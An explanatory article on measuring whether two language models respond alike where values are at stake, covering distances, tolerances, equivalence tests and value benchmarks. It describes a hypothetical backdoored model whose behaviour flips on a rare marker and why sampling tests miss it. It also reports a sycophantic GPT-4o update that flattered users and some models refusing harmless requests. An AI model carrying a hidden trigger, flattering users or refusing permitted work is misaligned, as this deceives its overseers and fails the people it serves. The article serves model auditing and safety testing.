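# Measuring whether two AI models respond alike where values are at stake

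## What is being compared, and what "approximately equal" can mean

A language model is a program that takes in text, assigns probabilities to possible continuations and writes one of them out. Developers train such models to be honest, avoid harm and treat people fairly, among other things, and they keep replacing old models with new ones. Anyone who replaces a model may want to know whether the new one has approximately the same values. Nobody can observe a model's values directly, but an observer can put both models in situations where something of value is at stake, record how each responds, and measure how far apart the responses are. The tools for doing this come from reward learning (the study of how to infer or specify what an artificial agent should pursue), research on the similarity of neural networks, and value tests for language models. None has become a standard metric.

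### Who needs the comparison

Developers face the question every time they update a model. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in its ChatGPT service, and began to undo the update three days after completing the rollout. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the offline evaluations generally looked good, as did a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers felt that the behaviour was slightly off, but the company launched because the other results were good. It had compared the new model with the old one in many ways, but had no deployment test for sycophancy, the behaviour that had changed.

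Distillation, which trains a small, cheap model to imitate a large one, raises the same worry that the small model may match the large one on the training topics but differ elsewhere. Customers who switch from one supplier's model to another's also face this problem, usually with less information. *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (You, 2026) adds the cases of a cloud provider that wants to retire a redundant model to save energy and a regulator who asks whether a new model brings additional risks or merely repackages existing ones.

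Similarity between models already has practical consequences for auditors in Europe. The safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI (GPAI) offers developers of the most advanced models a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act. Its chairs estimate on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page that this concerns about 5 to 15 developers. The glossary of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) defines a "similar model" as one assumed to have "materially similar capabilities, propensities, and affordances", and the propensities it lists include misalignment with human values and discriminatory bias. The definition doesn't specify a distance or a threshold for similarity. A developer need not publish a summary report on a model that counts as similarly safe or safer. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator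 Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), a developer also need not bring in outside evaluators for a model already proven comparably safe. A speaker in *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of a developer that trains three sizes of model at once, demonstrates the safety of the largest and applies similar mitigations to the next.

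### A working definition

The phrase "value-relevant response structure" has no standard definition, and researchers do not agree on what counts as a value in a machine. *Values in the Wild*, an analysis of hundreds of thousands of conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude, defines a value as any normative consideration that appears to influence a response to a subjective question. This definition is based on observable responses and makes no claim about the model's intrinsic properties. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) represents each value as a function that gives every object being judged a number for how far it promotes or demotes that value. For example, each of two routes to the same destination might get one number for efficiency and another for sustainability. An agent's value system builds on such functions.

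Because people share no universal set of values, *VAL-Bench* (Gupta, O'Shea and Barez, 2025) instead measures how consistent a model is, using 115,000 pairs of prompts drawn from real-life debates. This is useful to know about a single model, but it is weak evidence that two models respond alike, since two models that consistently took opposite positions would both score well.

A situation is value-relevant if the available responses differ in something a person could care about morally or practically, such as honesty, harm or fairness. For this comparison, a model is a rule that assigns a probability to each available response in each situation. Its response structure is how those probabilities depend on the features of the situation.

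The word "structure" matters because, as Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Value Benchmarks*, two systems can look alike item by item and still order their moral priorities differently when trade-offs are unavoidable. They had 12 language models rank 140 moral statements, then placed each ranking in nine columns of fixed size, with eight statements at the top, 28 in the middle and eight at the bottom. A statement can move up only if another moves down, so the result records an order of priority, which 140 separate ratings might not.

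To compare two models under this definition, somebody has to choose four things: a set of value-relevant situations, a weighting that fixes how much each situation counts (itself a value judgement), a distance between the two models' responses, and a tolerance, meaning the largest distance at which the models still count as approximately equal. In symbols, if M(x) stands for model M's response probabilities in situation x, w(x) for the weight of that situation and δ for the distance between two sets of probabilities, one natural choice is

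D(M, N) = Σ w(x) · δ(M(x), N(x)),

where the weights add up to 1. M and N are approximately equal when D(M, N) is no larger than the tolerance ε.

The experimenter has to give both models matched inputs, so that they face the same situations. You's proof shows that no amount of log data from ordinary use is enough to identify how a model differs from its peers when each model has received a different mix of inputs.

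### Four models and an unwelcome truth

To illustrate these choices, suppose an assistant knows something that its user would rather not hear, and can either tell the user or withhold it. Two features describe the situation, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The stakes, s, measure how much depends on the user knowing, and the distress, d, measures how much the news would hurt.

A convenient measure of a model's behaviour is its log-odds of telling, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability of telling to the probability of withholding. Log-odds of 0 mean the two are equally likely, positive values mean telling is more likely, and negative values mean withholding is more likely. Each additional unit multiplies the odds by about 2.72. Log-odds of L correspond to a probability of telling p = 1 / (1 + e^(−L)).

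| Model | Log-odds of telling | Probability of telling at s = d = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4s − 2d | 0.73 |
| B | 2s | 0.73 |
| C, no marker | 4s − 2d | 0.73 |
| C, marker present | −(4s − 2d) | 0.27 |
| D | 8s − 4d | 0.88 |

For model A at s = d = 0.5, the log-odds are 4 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 1. The odds are therefore 2.72 to 1, and the probability is 2.72 / 3.72, or 0.73. Model B has the same log-odds, but from a different calculation. Model D has log-odds of 2, which gives a probability of 0.88.

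Higher stakes make A more likely to tell, and greater distress makes it less likely. A is more likely to withhold than to tell once the distress is more than twice the stakes. Distress makes no difference to B, which is never more likely to withhold than to tell, and is equally likely to do either when nothing is at stake. A and B still agree exactly wherever stakes and distress are equal, because A's 4s − 2d then equals B's 2s.

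C behaves as A does unless the input contains a rare marker, such as an odd string of characters. When the marker is present, C tells where A would withhold, and vice versa. Security researchers would call this a backdoor if someone had planted it on purpose. D has the same tipping point as A and favours the same response in every situation, but with more certainty.

The four models also show why inputs must be matched, as You requires. At s = d = 1, model A has log-odds of 2, so it tells the truth with a probability of 0.88. A company that finds this rate in its logs could be running A where stakes are high or D where they are moderate, and more logs of the same kind would not help it tell which.

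### Distance and tolerance

When only two responses are available, the simplest distance in a single situation is the gap between the two models' probabilities of telling. The gaps can then be averaged across situations, or the largest can be taken, and the two methods give very different results for A and C. Suppose the marker appears in one situation out of 100,000. The average gap between A and C then cannot exceed 0.00001. Yet the gap is 0.96 in a situation with high stakes, no distress and the marker present, where A tells with a probability of 0.98 and C with a probability of 0.02.

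*AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) proposes something very close to the working definition above. It defines the distance between two agents as the largest distance between their output distributions over all possible inputs, and requires this to stay within ε. According to the paper, nobody knows how to evaluate this maximum, since there may be infinitely many possible inputs. An average is easy to estimate, but the paper describes it as unsuitable for existential risks, where the events that matter are extremely unlikely and have extremely high impact. In practice, a tester can report only the largest distance found so far, which is a lower bound on the maximum.

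The comparison also depends on whether distance is measured in probabilities or log-odds. At s = 1 and d = 0, A tells with a probability of 0.982 and D with a probability of 0.9997. These probabilities differ by less than 0.02, but A withholds an important truth 18 times in a thousand and D about once in three thousand. In log-odds, the two models are 4 units apart. Someone who cares about typical behaviour may reasonably prefer probabilities, but someone who runs the assistant a million times a day may want a scale that reflects the difference in rare failures.

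Most usable distances are pseudometrics. A function D on pairs of models is a pseudometric if it is never negative and, for any models M, N and P:

- D(M, M) = 0;
- D(M, N) = D(N, M);
- D(M, P) ≤ D(M, N) + D(N, P), the triangle inequality.

A full metric also requires that D(M, N) = 0 only when M and N are identical. Comparisons of models usually cannot meet this condition. If a tester uses only situations with equal stakes and distress, the distance between A and B is exactly 0, although the two models differ nearly everywhere else. *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey of such measures by Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), describes how researchers who study networks' internals usually relax the condition. They require the distance to be 0 exactly when two objects are equivalent, under the researcher's chosen notion of equivalence. Symmetry can fail too. The Kullback–Leibler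 divergence, which developers use in fine-tuning to keep a new model close to the old one, generally changes when the two models swap places.

Even with a good distance, being close to a safe model does not by itself show that a model is safe. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* sets out the further assumptions needed. Suppose an unknown function g scores models, with scores of 0 or below acceptable, and the scores of two models never differ by more than the distance between them (g is then called 1-Lipschitz). If a reference model has a margin, so that g is at most −ε, then every model within ε of it scores at most 0 and is acceptable. The argument depends on which reference models people trust, which distance they use and how large they set ε. In one of the paper's illustrations, the reference models are all those trained with at most 10^24 operations, the distance is the difference in the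 logarithm of training compute, and ε = 1. Training compute is easy to measure, but A, B, C and D could all have used the same amount. The Lipschitz assumption fails whenever the distance misses something that matters for safety, and an average over ordinary prompts almost entirely misses C's marker.

### Ten small updates

Approximate equality, unlike exact equality, does not carry over from one comparison to the next. M can be approximately equal to N, and N to P, without M being approximately equal to P. Suppose a developer updates a model ten times, and each update lowers the probability of telling by 0.02 throughout the test set. With a tolerance of 0.1, every version is approximately equal to the one before it. But a model that began at 0.73 ends at 0.53, which differs from the original by 0.2, twice the tolerance. The difference from the original first exceeds the tolerance at the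 sixth update, when it reaches 0.12.

The triangle inequality means only that the total distance cannot exceed the sum of the steps. Updates that push in different directions partly cancel, so the total reaches 0.2 only when all ten push the same way. A steady pressure in training could cause this. OpenAI observed that user feedback can favour more agreeable responses. Its early assessment of the failed update was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may have tipped the model into sycophancy when combined.

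Drug regulators have long called a version of this "bio-creep". A new drug passes if it is not worse than an existing one by more than a set margin, the next drug passes against that one, and the standard falls. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, studied the same process in diagnostic software that its makers keep retraining. They considered two simple rules for approving updates automatically, one that tests each candidate against the first approved version and one that tests it against the current version. In their simulations, simple policies without guarantees on error rates regularly produced bio-creep. Policies that controlled errors over the whole sequence of tests reduced it while refusing few additional useful updates.

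A developer who wants to preserve a model's values can apply the first rule by comparing every update with the original model. This stops small differences from adding up from one update to the next, but over a long series of tests some bad updates will still pass by chance. The analogy is also limited because a distance between values shows only how far a model has moved, not whether it has improved. A diagnostic test has better and worse results, so its maker can demand an improvement on one measure in exchange for a small loss on another.

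*AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* allows new models to become trusted references gradually. A model within ε of a trusted one may go into use, but it can serve as a reference for later comparisons only after a period in which its own behaviour has justified trusting it.

### What the tester can see

The tester's access to the two models limits which distances the tester can compute. A tester who sees only outputs, as an ordinary customer does, observes whether the assistant told the truth or withheld it on each occasion, and has to repeat the situation many times to estimate a probability. If the true probability is 0.73, a hundred repetitions leave a standard error of 0.044, more than twice the size of one of the ten small updates. Reducing the error to 0.01 takes nearly 2,000 repetitions for one situation and one model. If the operator has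 set the model always to give its most probable response, repetition adds no information, and the tester cannot distinguish A from D.

Access to output probabilities makes most of this sampling unnecessary. It also reveals the difference between 0.73 and 0.88, which a single answer hides. But a language model's probabilities are for words, while the comparison is about acts such as telling and withholding. A person or another program therefore has to sort the possible texts into responses, in the same way for both models. Klabunde and colleagues can skip this step because they limit their survey of output measures to classification, where they can assume that the first column of one model's output means the same as the first column of the other's.

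A tester who has a model's weights, the numbers set by training, can compute everything else. This includes activations, the internal activity that an input produces, and gradients, the rates at which a response changes with the input or the weights. The Future of Life Institute lists activations, gradients and logits (the raw scores behind the output probabilities) among the kinds of access that signatories of the EU code are to give outside evaluators, along with the model versions that have the fewest safety mitigations. Few people outside the developing company have such access to a closed model.

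Sometimes the tester has even less information. *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems* (Xu, Bikakis and colleagues, 2025), which studies image and video classifiers, includes a level of comparison where only totals are available, meaning how often a system mistook one class for another, without the individual cases. Totals allow comparison with old systems that nobody can run any more, but they don't show whether two systems err in the same cases. Two assistants that each tell the truth in 70% of cases may withhold it from entirely different people.

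### Which differences to ignore

Every measure ignores some differences, and whoever picks a measure should know which ones. Some differences are harmless to ignore. An engineer can renumber a network's neurons without changing what the network does, so a comparison of internals ought to give the same result before and after. Reward functions can also differ without favouring different behaviour. Klabunde and colleagues set a strict general requirement that a measure should ignore every change that leaves the compared objects equivalent, and no other change.

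For values, it is harder to decide which differences matter. A measure based only on the favoured response treats A and D as the same model, which is partly reasonable because both trade stakes against distress at the same rate. But D tells its user an important truth more reliably. Even differences in wording and tone, which seem safer to leave out, can matter. Some of OpenAI's testers were more concerned about the April update's tone and style than about sycophancy, which nobody had explicitly flagged in the hands-on tests. The apparent change of manner turned out to include a change in how the model treated people in distress.

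A comparison of values should also exclude differences in ability, but often cannot. The European Commission's definition of a similar model covers both capabilities and propensities, which suits a regulator concerned with overall risk. In the invented example, the stakes and the distress are given as numbers. A real assistant has to infer them from what the user writes, so a model that misses signs of distress will respond much as B does, even if it would respond exactly as A does to obvious distress.

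## Comparing behaviour on test scenarios that force a choice between values

Two models with different values can still answer most requests alike. A model trained to put honesty first and a model trained to please will both give a cake recipe to a user who asks for one. Their answers can differ when the answer that would please the user is misleading. A tester comparing values through behaviour therefore needs scenarios in which a model cannot fully act on one value without compromising another.

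### A stress test with 300,000 requests

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) produced a large set of scenarios that force a choice between values. They used them to look for faults in model specifications, the documents in which developers set out how a model should behave. They reasoned that models trained on the same clear specification should respond alike, so strong disagreement suggests a gap or contradiction in the specification. Researchers can also use the responses to compare the models.

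The researchers began with the 3,307 values that the *Values in the Wild* analysis had found in conversations with Claude. They drew 150,000 random pairs of these values and had language models write a request for each pair that set the two against each other. In one request, which pits task adherence against business optimisation, a user with a board meeting in 30 minutes wants a paragraph saying, without caveats, that a move to the cloud will definitely halve IT costs. Neutral requests often draw mild answers, so the researchers added variants in which the user already leans towards one of the values, which tripled the number of requests. Three models (Claude 4 Opus, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3) each wrote about a third. About 410,000 requests remained after the researchers removed refusals and unfinished texts, and over 300,000 of these were distinct enough for the main analysis.

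Twelve models answered each request: five from Anthropic, five from OpenAI, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4. The researchers scored the answers in two stages because they found that asking a judge model directly for a number often gave unreliable scores. Claude 4 Opus first wrote a rubric for each request that ranked possible answering strategies from 0 (strongly opposing a value) to 6 (strongly favouring it). A judge model then matched each of the twelve responses to a strategy in the rubric. Every response received two scores, one for each value in the pair.

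The disagreement on a request x is the standard deviation of the twelve scores, taken for whichever of the two values divides the models more:

disagreement(x) = max over the two values v of SD(r₁ᵛ, …, r₁₂ᵛ),

where rᵢᵛ is model i's score for value v. The researchers counted disagreement as high from 1.5 upwards. A standard deviation that large guarantees that at least two models are 3 or more points apart, which is the distance from neutral to either end of the scale.

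### What the twelve models did

On over 220,000 requests, at least one pair of models differed meaningfully. On more than 70,000 of these, the models diverged strongly, with some favouring a value and others opposing it. When asked whether an internet company should charge poor rural customers less, Claude Opus 4 argued strongly for the lower price on grounds of equity, while GPT-4.1 stressed profitability.

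Some differences between models corresponded to their developers. In a post accompanying the paper, Zhang and colleagues report that Claude models prioritised ethical responsibility and intellectual integrity more often than the others did. OpenAI's models tended to favour efficiency, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 tended to favour emotional depth. Other values, such as business effectiveness and social equity, showed no clear pattern by developer, even though one model could express such a value 4.5 times as often as another, so models need to be tested even when their developer is known.

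The researchers wrote the requests to make the models disagree, so these counts do not measure how often models disagree in ordinary use. Some differences also come from something other than the model's training. Claude 4 Opus and Claude 4 Sonnet often diverged on biology because Anthropic had placed a separate safety filter around Opus, which blocked even a request for a study plan in synthetic biology. A customer comparing how the products behave should count that as a difference, but a developer testing whether training changed the model should switch the filter off or leave those requests out.

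The researchers state two limits that affect any comparison made this way. The values came from Claude's own traffic, so the list favours those Claude models tend to express and may omit some expressed mainly by other developers' models. Claude models also did most of the judging. If a judge is equally harsh on every model, the error largely cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. But a Claude judge may read Claude's style differently from Grok's, and an error of that kind wouldn't cancel.

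The study also reports how well Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed when judging whether responses by OpenAI's models complied with OpenAI's published specification. Fleiss' kappa was 0.42, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Across 5,000 responses, Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% as problematic and the other two flagged about 36%. Agreement on compliance does not show how reliably a judge scores a response on the scale from 0 to 6. A tester who relies on rubric scores has to check that separately, for instance by having a second judge from another developer rescore a sample.

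Compliance is too coarse for comparing models. When a user in a dangerous area asked how to build tools for self-defence, all five OpenAI models declined to explain how to make a firearm, and the judges rated all five compliant. Some also suggested legal ways to stay safe, while others only refused. A distance based on compliance would be 0 for these responses, even though the user would immediately notice the difference.

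### From scores to a distance between two models

The standard deviation across twelve models doesn't reliably show how much any two of them differ. If eleven models score 1 on a request and the twelfth scores 6, the standard deviation is about 1.4, which is below the threshold for high disagreement, even though the twelfth model is 5 points from all the others. To catch such cases, Zhang and colleagues separately count outliers, which are responses at least 4 points away from those of nine or more of the other eleven models. Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the most outliers, Grok 4 because it complied where others held back, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet because it refused requests that others treated as harmless.

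For two models M and N it is simpler to use the gap between their scores. Let m₁(x) and m₂(x) be M's average scores on request x for the two values, taken over repeated runs, and let n₁(x) and n₂(x) be N's. A distance between 0 and 1 is then

D(M, N) = Σ w(x) · max(|m₁(x) − n₁(x)|, |m₂(x) − n₂(x)|) / 6,

where the weights w(x) add up to 1 (how to choose them is itself a question of values, which a later section takes up). This distance is a pseudometric. A tester should also keep the signed gaps. If a new version scores half a point lower on honesty in nearly every request, the average size of the gap is small, but its constant direction is a warning.

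The formula uses average scores because language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a single answer can mislead. In the scenario where the assistant can tell its user an unwelcome truth or withhold it, telling scores 6 for honesty and withholding scores 0. At s = d = 0.5, model A tells with a probability of 0.73. Two answers from A therefore differ with a probability of 2 × 0.73 × 0.27, or 0.39, and the average gap between them is 0.39 × 6, or about 2.4 points on the rubric. Single answers from A and D differ with a probability of only 0.32, because D is more consistent, so comparing single answers would make A seem more like D than like itself.

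A baseline from repeated runs of each model corrects this. Double the chance that answers from two different models disagree, then subtract the chance that each model disagrees with itself:

| Compared with A at s = d = 0.5 | Chance that single answers differ | Result after subtracting both baselines |
|---|---|---|
| A, run again | 0.39 | 0 |
| B | 0.39 | 0 |
| C, no marker | 0.39 | 0 |
| D | 0.32 | 0.04 |
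| C, marker present | 0.61 | 0.43 |

When there are two possible responses, the corrected figure equals 2(p − q)², where p and q are the two models' probabilities of telling. It is 0 exactly when the probabilities match, and its square root is proportional to the gap between them.

### How much models differ from themselves

The baseline varies from model to model. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that Claude models gave the same judgement 97.5% to 98.8% of the time when asked moral questions again in exactly the same words two to four weeks later. A GPT model did so only 85.6% of the time, after a matter of days. If two models agreed on 90% of such questions, that would be a real difference measured against the Claude baseline, but well within the noise measured against the GPT one.

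Repeating a prompt word for word still gives too low a baseline for some purposes. *Testing for LLM response differences* (2025) shows that a seemingly irrelevant change, such as adding dots after the initials in a name, can shift the distribution of responses enough for a statistical test to detect a difference, given many samples. The paper therefore proposes a test that compares the responses with those to a set of rewordings the user considers equivalent. To compare values this way, an evaluator would give each model several paraphrases of every scenario and check whether responses differ more between models than between paraphrases.

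One difference that passes this check is in how strictly models review scientific papers. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) had two versions of Anthropic's Opus model rate the same 24 papers. In one condition, Opus 4.6 accepted 95% of them and Opus 5.5 accepted 21%. The researchers then changed the instructions, for example by stating that a venue accepts about 30% of submissions, and replaced the system prompt with a single line. No model's acceptance rate moved by more than 25 percentage points, and the gap between the versions stayed between 43 and 79 points. The sample is small, but the gap is hard to attribute to the wording of the prompts because it was so much larger than their effect.

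### Tests of whether two interfaces serve the same model

Researchers have worked out the statistics in more detail for a related problem, in which customers want to check whether a supplier has swapped or altered a model. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats this as a two-sample test. The tester sends the same prompts to a trusted copy of the model and to the supplier's interface, collects several completions from each, and tests whether both sets could have come from the same distribution.

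Their measure is the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. It uses a kernel, a function that scores how similar two texts are. The tester adds the average similarity within the first sample to the average within the second, then subtracts twice the average similarity between the samples. If both samples come from the same model, the result should be close to 0. The last column of the table above is an MMD with a kernel that is 1 when two responses are the same act and 0 otherwise. To judge whether a result is large, the tester again uses a baseline from repeated runs, repeatedly drawing both samples from the trusted model to see how large the MMD gets by chance.

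The kernel that worked best for Gao and colleagues counts the positions at which two completions have the same token (a word or part of a word). With 25 prompts and an average of ten completions per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4%, so it caught a typical alteration about three times in four. The alterations included storing the weights at lower precision and adding a hidden watermark to the text. In the summer of 2024, the researchers tested 31 commercial interfaces to Meta's Llama models, for less than a dollar each, and found that 11 served something different from the weights Meta had released.

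This test is too sensitive for comparing values. Gao and colleagues trained a Llama model further on computer code, and after only 42 training steps their test could usually detect the change from the model's continuations of Wikipedia articles. Nearly any update would fail such a test, including one that left every value-relevant response unchanged. The test may also miss changes in values, because a refusal or a lie can share many words with an honest answer. The remedy is to change the kernel so that it compares acts. *AgentProv* (2026) does this for agents, models that carry out tasks by calling software tools. It classifies which option the agent chose in each prepared situation and computes the MMD on those choices. To compare values, a tester could compute the MMD on whether each response tells or withholds information, or on rubric scores.

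Later work shows how much the results depend on the baseline. The rank-based test in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) takes only one completion per prompt from the supplier. According to *DiFR* (2025), the tester typically generates 100 completions with a trusted copy and ranks the supplier's completion among them by how probable its tokens are. If the models are the same, all ranks should be equally common. But honest suppliers also differ from one another, because they choose their own temperature (which controls randomness), repetition penalties and default instructions. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, raised the threshold of each test until it tolerated a range of honest settings. With 200 requests, adapted versions of the MMD test and the rank-based test then completely failed to detect a supplier that secretly answered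 one request in ten with another model.

The company's own method did better, with a detection rate of at least 0.69 in 13 of 16 settings, though it too failed completely in one setting, where the substitute was an older release of the same model. The method first adjusts for a general shift in how surprising the text is, then counts the individual responses that remain surprising. The company compared its product with its own adaptations of rival methods, so an independent comparison would be useful. With any method, the more variation a tester agrees to ignore, the larger a real difference must be for the test to detect it.

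### Failing to find a difference

All these tests assume that the two models are the same and look for evidence against that assumption. Liu and Gandy (2026) explain in *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* that failing to find a difference does not establish sameness, because the test may have had too little data. With a very large sample, the test finds a difference, however slight, between almost any two models. Neither result shows whether the two models are approximately equal.

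Equivalence testing turns the assumption round. The tester chooses a margin θ in advance, assumes that the distance is at least θ, and concludes that the models are equivalent only if the data make this assumption untenable. In symbols, the test weighs

H₀: D(M, N) ≥ θ against H₁: D(M, N) < θ.

The margin is what the first section called the tolerance. A shortage of data now counts against the claim of equality.

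Suppose a tester runs one scenario 100 times on each of two models, with a tolerance of 0.1 on the probability of telling the user the truth. Near a probability of 0.73, the standard error of the difference between the two rates is about 0.063, so an ordinary test at the 5% level detects a difference only if the observed gap exceeds 0.12. If the true probabilities are 0.73 and 0.63, this test misses the difference about two times in three, and a careless tester would conclude that the models are the same. The equivalence test requires the observed gap plus 1.645 standard errors to be below 0.1. With 100 runs of each model, 1.645 standard errors is already 0.103, so the models would fail even if both told the truth exactly 73 times. Passing requires at least 107 runs of each model, and giving two identical models an 80% chance of passing requires about 340.

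Liu and Gandy extend the idea from single rates to whole distributions, using the MMD as the distance. One version of their test relies on a normal approximation and can declare equivalence too often when the margin is small. Another version resamples the data, which controls this error rate but requires larger samples to recognise models that are close. They also suggest setting the margin from the data, as the smallest difference that the test could detect with a chosen power. This gives testers with less data a wider margin, which may suit a statistician validating a simulation. But how large a change in honesty is acceptable depends on what the change would do to users, not on how much data the tester has.

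### What versions of the same model have done

Few studies that compare versions of a model meet this standard. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reviews several and notes that none states the smallest change it could have detected. The closest thing to a baseline it found is in Chen, Zaharia and Zou's 2024 comparison of the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, where answers from the same version differed 2.8% and 7.0% of the time.

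The changes reported in the review are still large enough to take seriously. Naser (2026) traced shifts in moral values across released versions of 14 models. Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same model name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. A supplier can update a model without changing its name, so customers may be using a different model without having chosen to switch. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* also found drift under an unchanged name but could not identify the cause. It recommends repeating part of the old test before combining results from different dates.

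Developers can also compare a model's responses at different points during training. *Value Drifts* (2025) follows small Llama and Qwen models through post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, and records how often they support or oppose a position on topics such as climate change. It measures how far the stance shifts, and when, for each topic and training method. Comparing finished models shows only that a value changed, while this record also shows which stage of training changed it.

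### Asking models about their values

Scenario tests need thousands of responses and a judge. A questionnaire takes less work because the model just picks a number on a scale. Two papers from September 2026 use such answers to calculate distances between models.

*Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (Shao, Tao and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models seven questionnaires written for people, on topics such as moral foundations, utilitarian judgement and social dominance. Each model answered all 157 items five times in Chinese and five times in English. The answers were turned into a profile of 20 numbers for each model, and models were compared by the distance between their profiles. Repeated runs of one model were much closer together than runs of different models. A classifier identified which model had produced a set of answers about 84%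 of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were the closest pair, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and the smaller Flash-Lite were clearly apart.

The profiles have many gaps because some models often declined to answer or gave an answer that matched none of the options. DeepSeek-V3.2 gave no valid answer to 38% of the items, even after up to five attempts. Shao and colleagues treat these gaps as data, and the model could be identified from the gaps alone at least two-thirds of the time. The moral foundations questionnaire, which most closely concerns values in the sense used here, was also the most sensitive to a change in the instructions.

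A profile of averages hides how much a model varies. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, instead describe each of 106 models by a distribution over ten basic values from the theory of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, such as achievement, benevolence and security. They put 150,000 queries to each model and compared the results with survey answers from about 95,000 people. Their measure is the 2-Wasserstein distance, roughly the least effort needed to reshape one distribution into the other. For two normal distributions of a single value, with means μ₁ and μ₂ and standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, it is

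W₂ = √[(μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)²].

Two models with the same mean of 0.5 and standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.2 are therefore 0.1 apart, although comparing averages would give a distance of 0. The researchers found that the largest distance between any two countries was 0.484, and that most models were further than this from even the closest country. Differences in the mean accounted for about 92% of the squared distance, so in this case comparing averages would have shown most of the gap.

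Of the two papers' measures, the profile distance suits checking whether a model still answers as it did last month. The Wasserstein distance is better when the spread of answers matters, for example if a model that used to give steady advice now gives contradictory advice to different users. Neither measure reveals much about A and B. Both models might strongly agree that honesty matters and that kindness matters, because the questions never make them give up one for the other.

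### Stated values and chosen actions

A deeper problem with questionnaires is that a model's stated values can differ from what it does. Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025), in *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, tested this with 56 values in 132 settings, each pairing one of 12 countries with one of 11 topics. They asked seven models how far they agreed with each value in each setting. In a separate task, each model chose between two described actions, one that expressed the value and one that went against it. The models' choices conflicted with their stated views in 14% to 19% of the 7,392 cases, depending on the model. For example, one model disagreed with seeking social power at work in India but chose the action in which it made decisions for the team and enforced its own deadlines.

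Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o-mini had nearly the same rate of conflict between stated values and actions, about 15%. When the two conflicted, Claude Sonnet 4 mostly endorsed a value and then chose the action against it (903 cases, versus 203 the other way), while GPT-4o-mini more often rejected a value and then acted on it (729 cases versus 415). A tester who knew only the models' stated values and the average error would therefore mispredict their actions in different directions.

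Choosing a described action is still answering a multiple-choice question. Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026), in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, moved closer to actual use by having four models write advice to people facing dilemmas. A judge model decided which of Schwartz's ten values the advice encouraged or discouraged, and the researchers compared these labels with what the advising model had earlier said should be encouraged in the same dilemma. They measured agreement with the macro-F1 score, which averages accuracy over the categories and reaches 1 for perfect agreement. The models scored between about 0.40 and 0.50, compared with about 0.30 for random labels. Reasoning step by step before answering lowered the score in three of the four models.

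Part of this gap may be measurement error. The judge's labels agreed only moderately with human annotators' labels (a kappa of about 0.62), and advice that doesn't mention a value counts as neutral on it, even if the value was irrelevant to what the user needed to hear. Still, two studies with different methods support the conclusion that similar questionnaire answers are weak evidence that two models will act alike. A tester with the resources to observe actions should do so.

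### What a set of scenarios can miss

Comparing actions can reveal a difference between two models only if some scenarios lead them to act differently. Suppose the stakes and the distress are equal in every test scenario, perhaps because the writer assumed that important news is always painful. Models A and B agree exactly in such scenarios, so more repetitions or a better judge won't separate them, and an equivalence test with enough data will correctly conclude that they are equivalent on these scenarios. Once in use, however, only A will usually withhold painful news of little importance, such as a cruel remark by a stranger. Varying stakes and distress separately, as the next section describes, solves this problem.

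Even a well-designed set of scenarios can miss model C's disagreement with A. Suppose a tester gives both models n scenarios, drawn independently from the situations they will meet in use, and finds none in which they favour different responses. If the true rate of disagreement were p, the chance of seeing none would be (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the models disagree in fewer than about 3/n of situations, or one in a thousand if n is 3,000.

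If C's marker appears in one situation per million, a run of 3,000 tests has a 99.7% chance (0.999999³⁰⁰⁰) of containing no marker. The tester would need about three million scenarios for a 95% chance of including at least one. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* mentions work by Zanbaghi and colleagues (2025) that detects planted hidden behaviour from changes in a model's answers to a fixed set of questions. This can work when planting the behaviour also changes ordinary responses. C as defined here matches A exactly on every input without the marker, so its ordinary responses show no such change.

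The bound can also be wrong, without any sign of it, if the scenarios are not independent draws from ordinary use. Three variants of one request, for example, are not independent. Zhang and colleagues estimate that at least 150,000 of their 300,000 requests concern different topics or different opinions. If those 150,000 were independent draws from ordinary use and two models never disagreed on them, the bound would be one in 50,000, and the tests would still miss C's marker 86% of the time. The researchers wrote the requests to provoke conflict, however, so the requests are better at finding differences but cannot support a bound on how often differences occur in practice.

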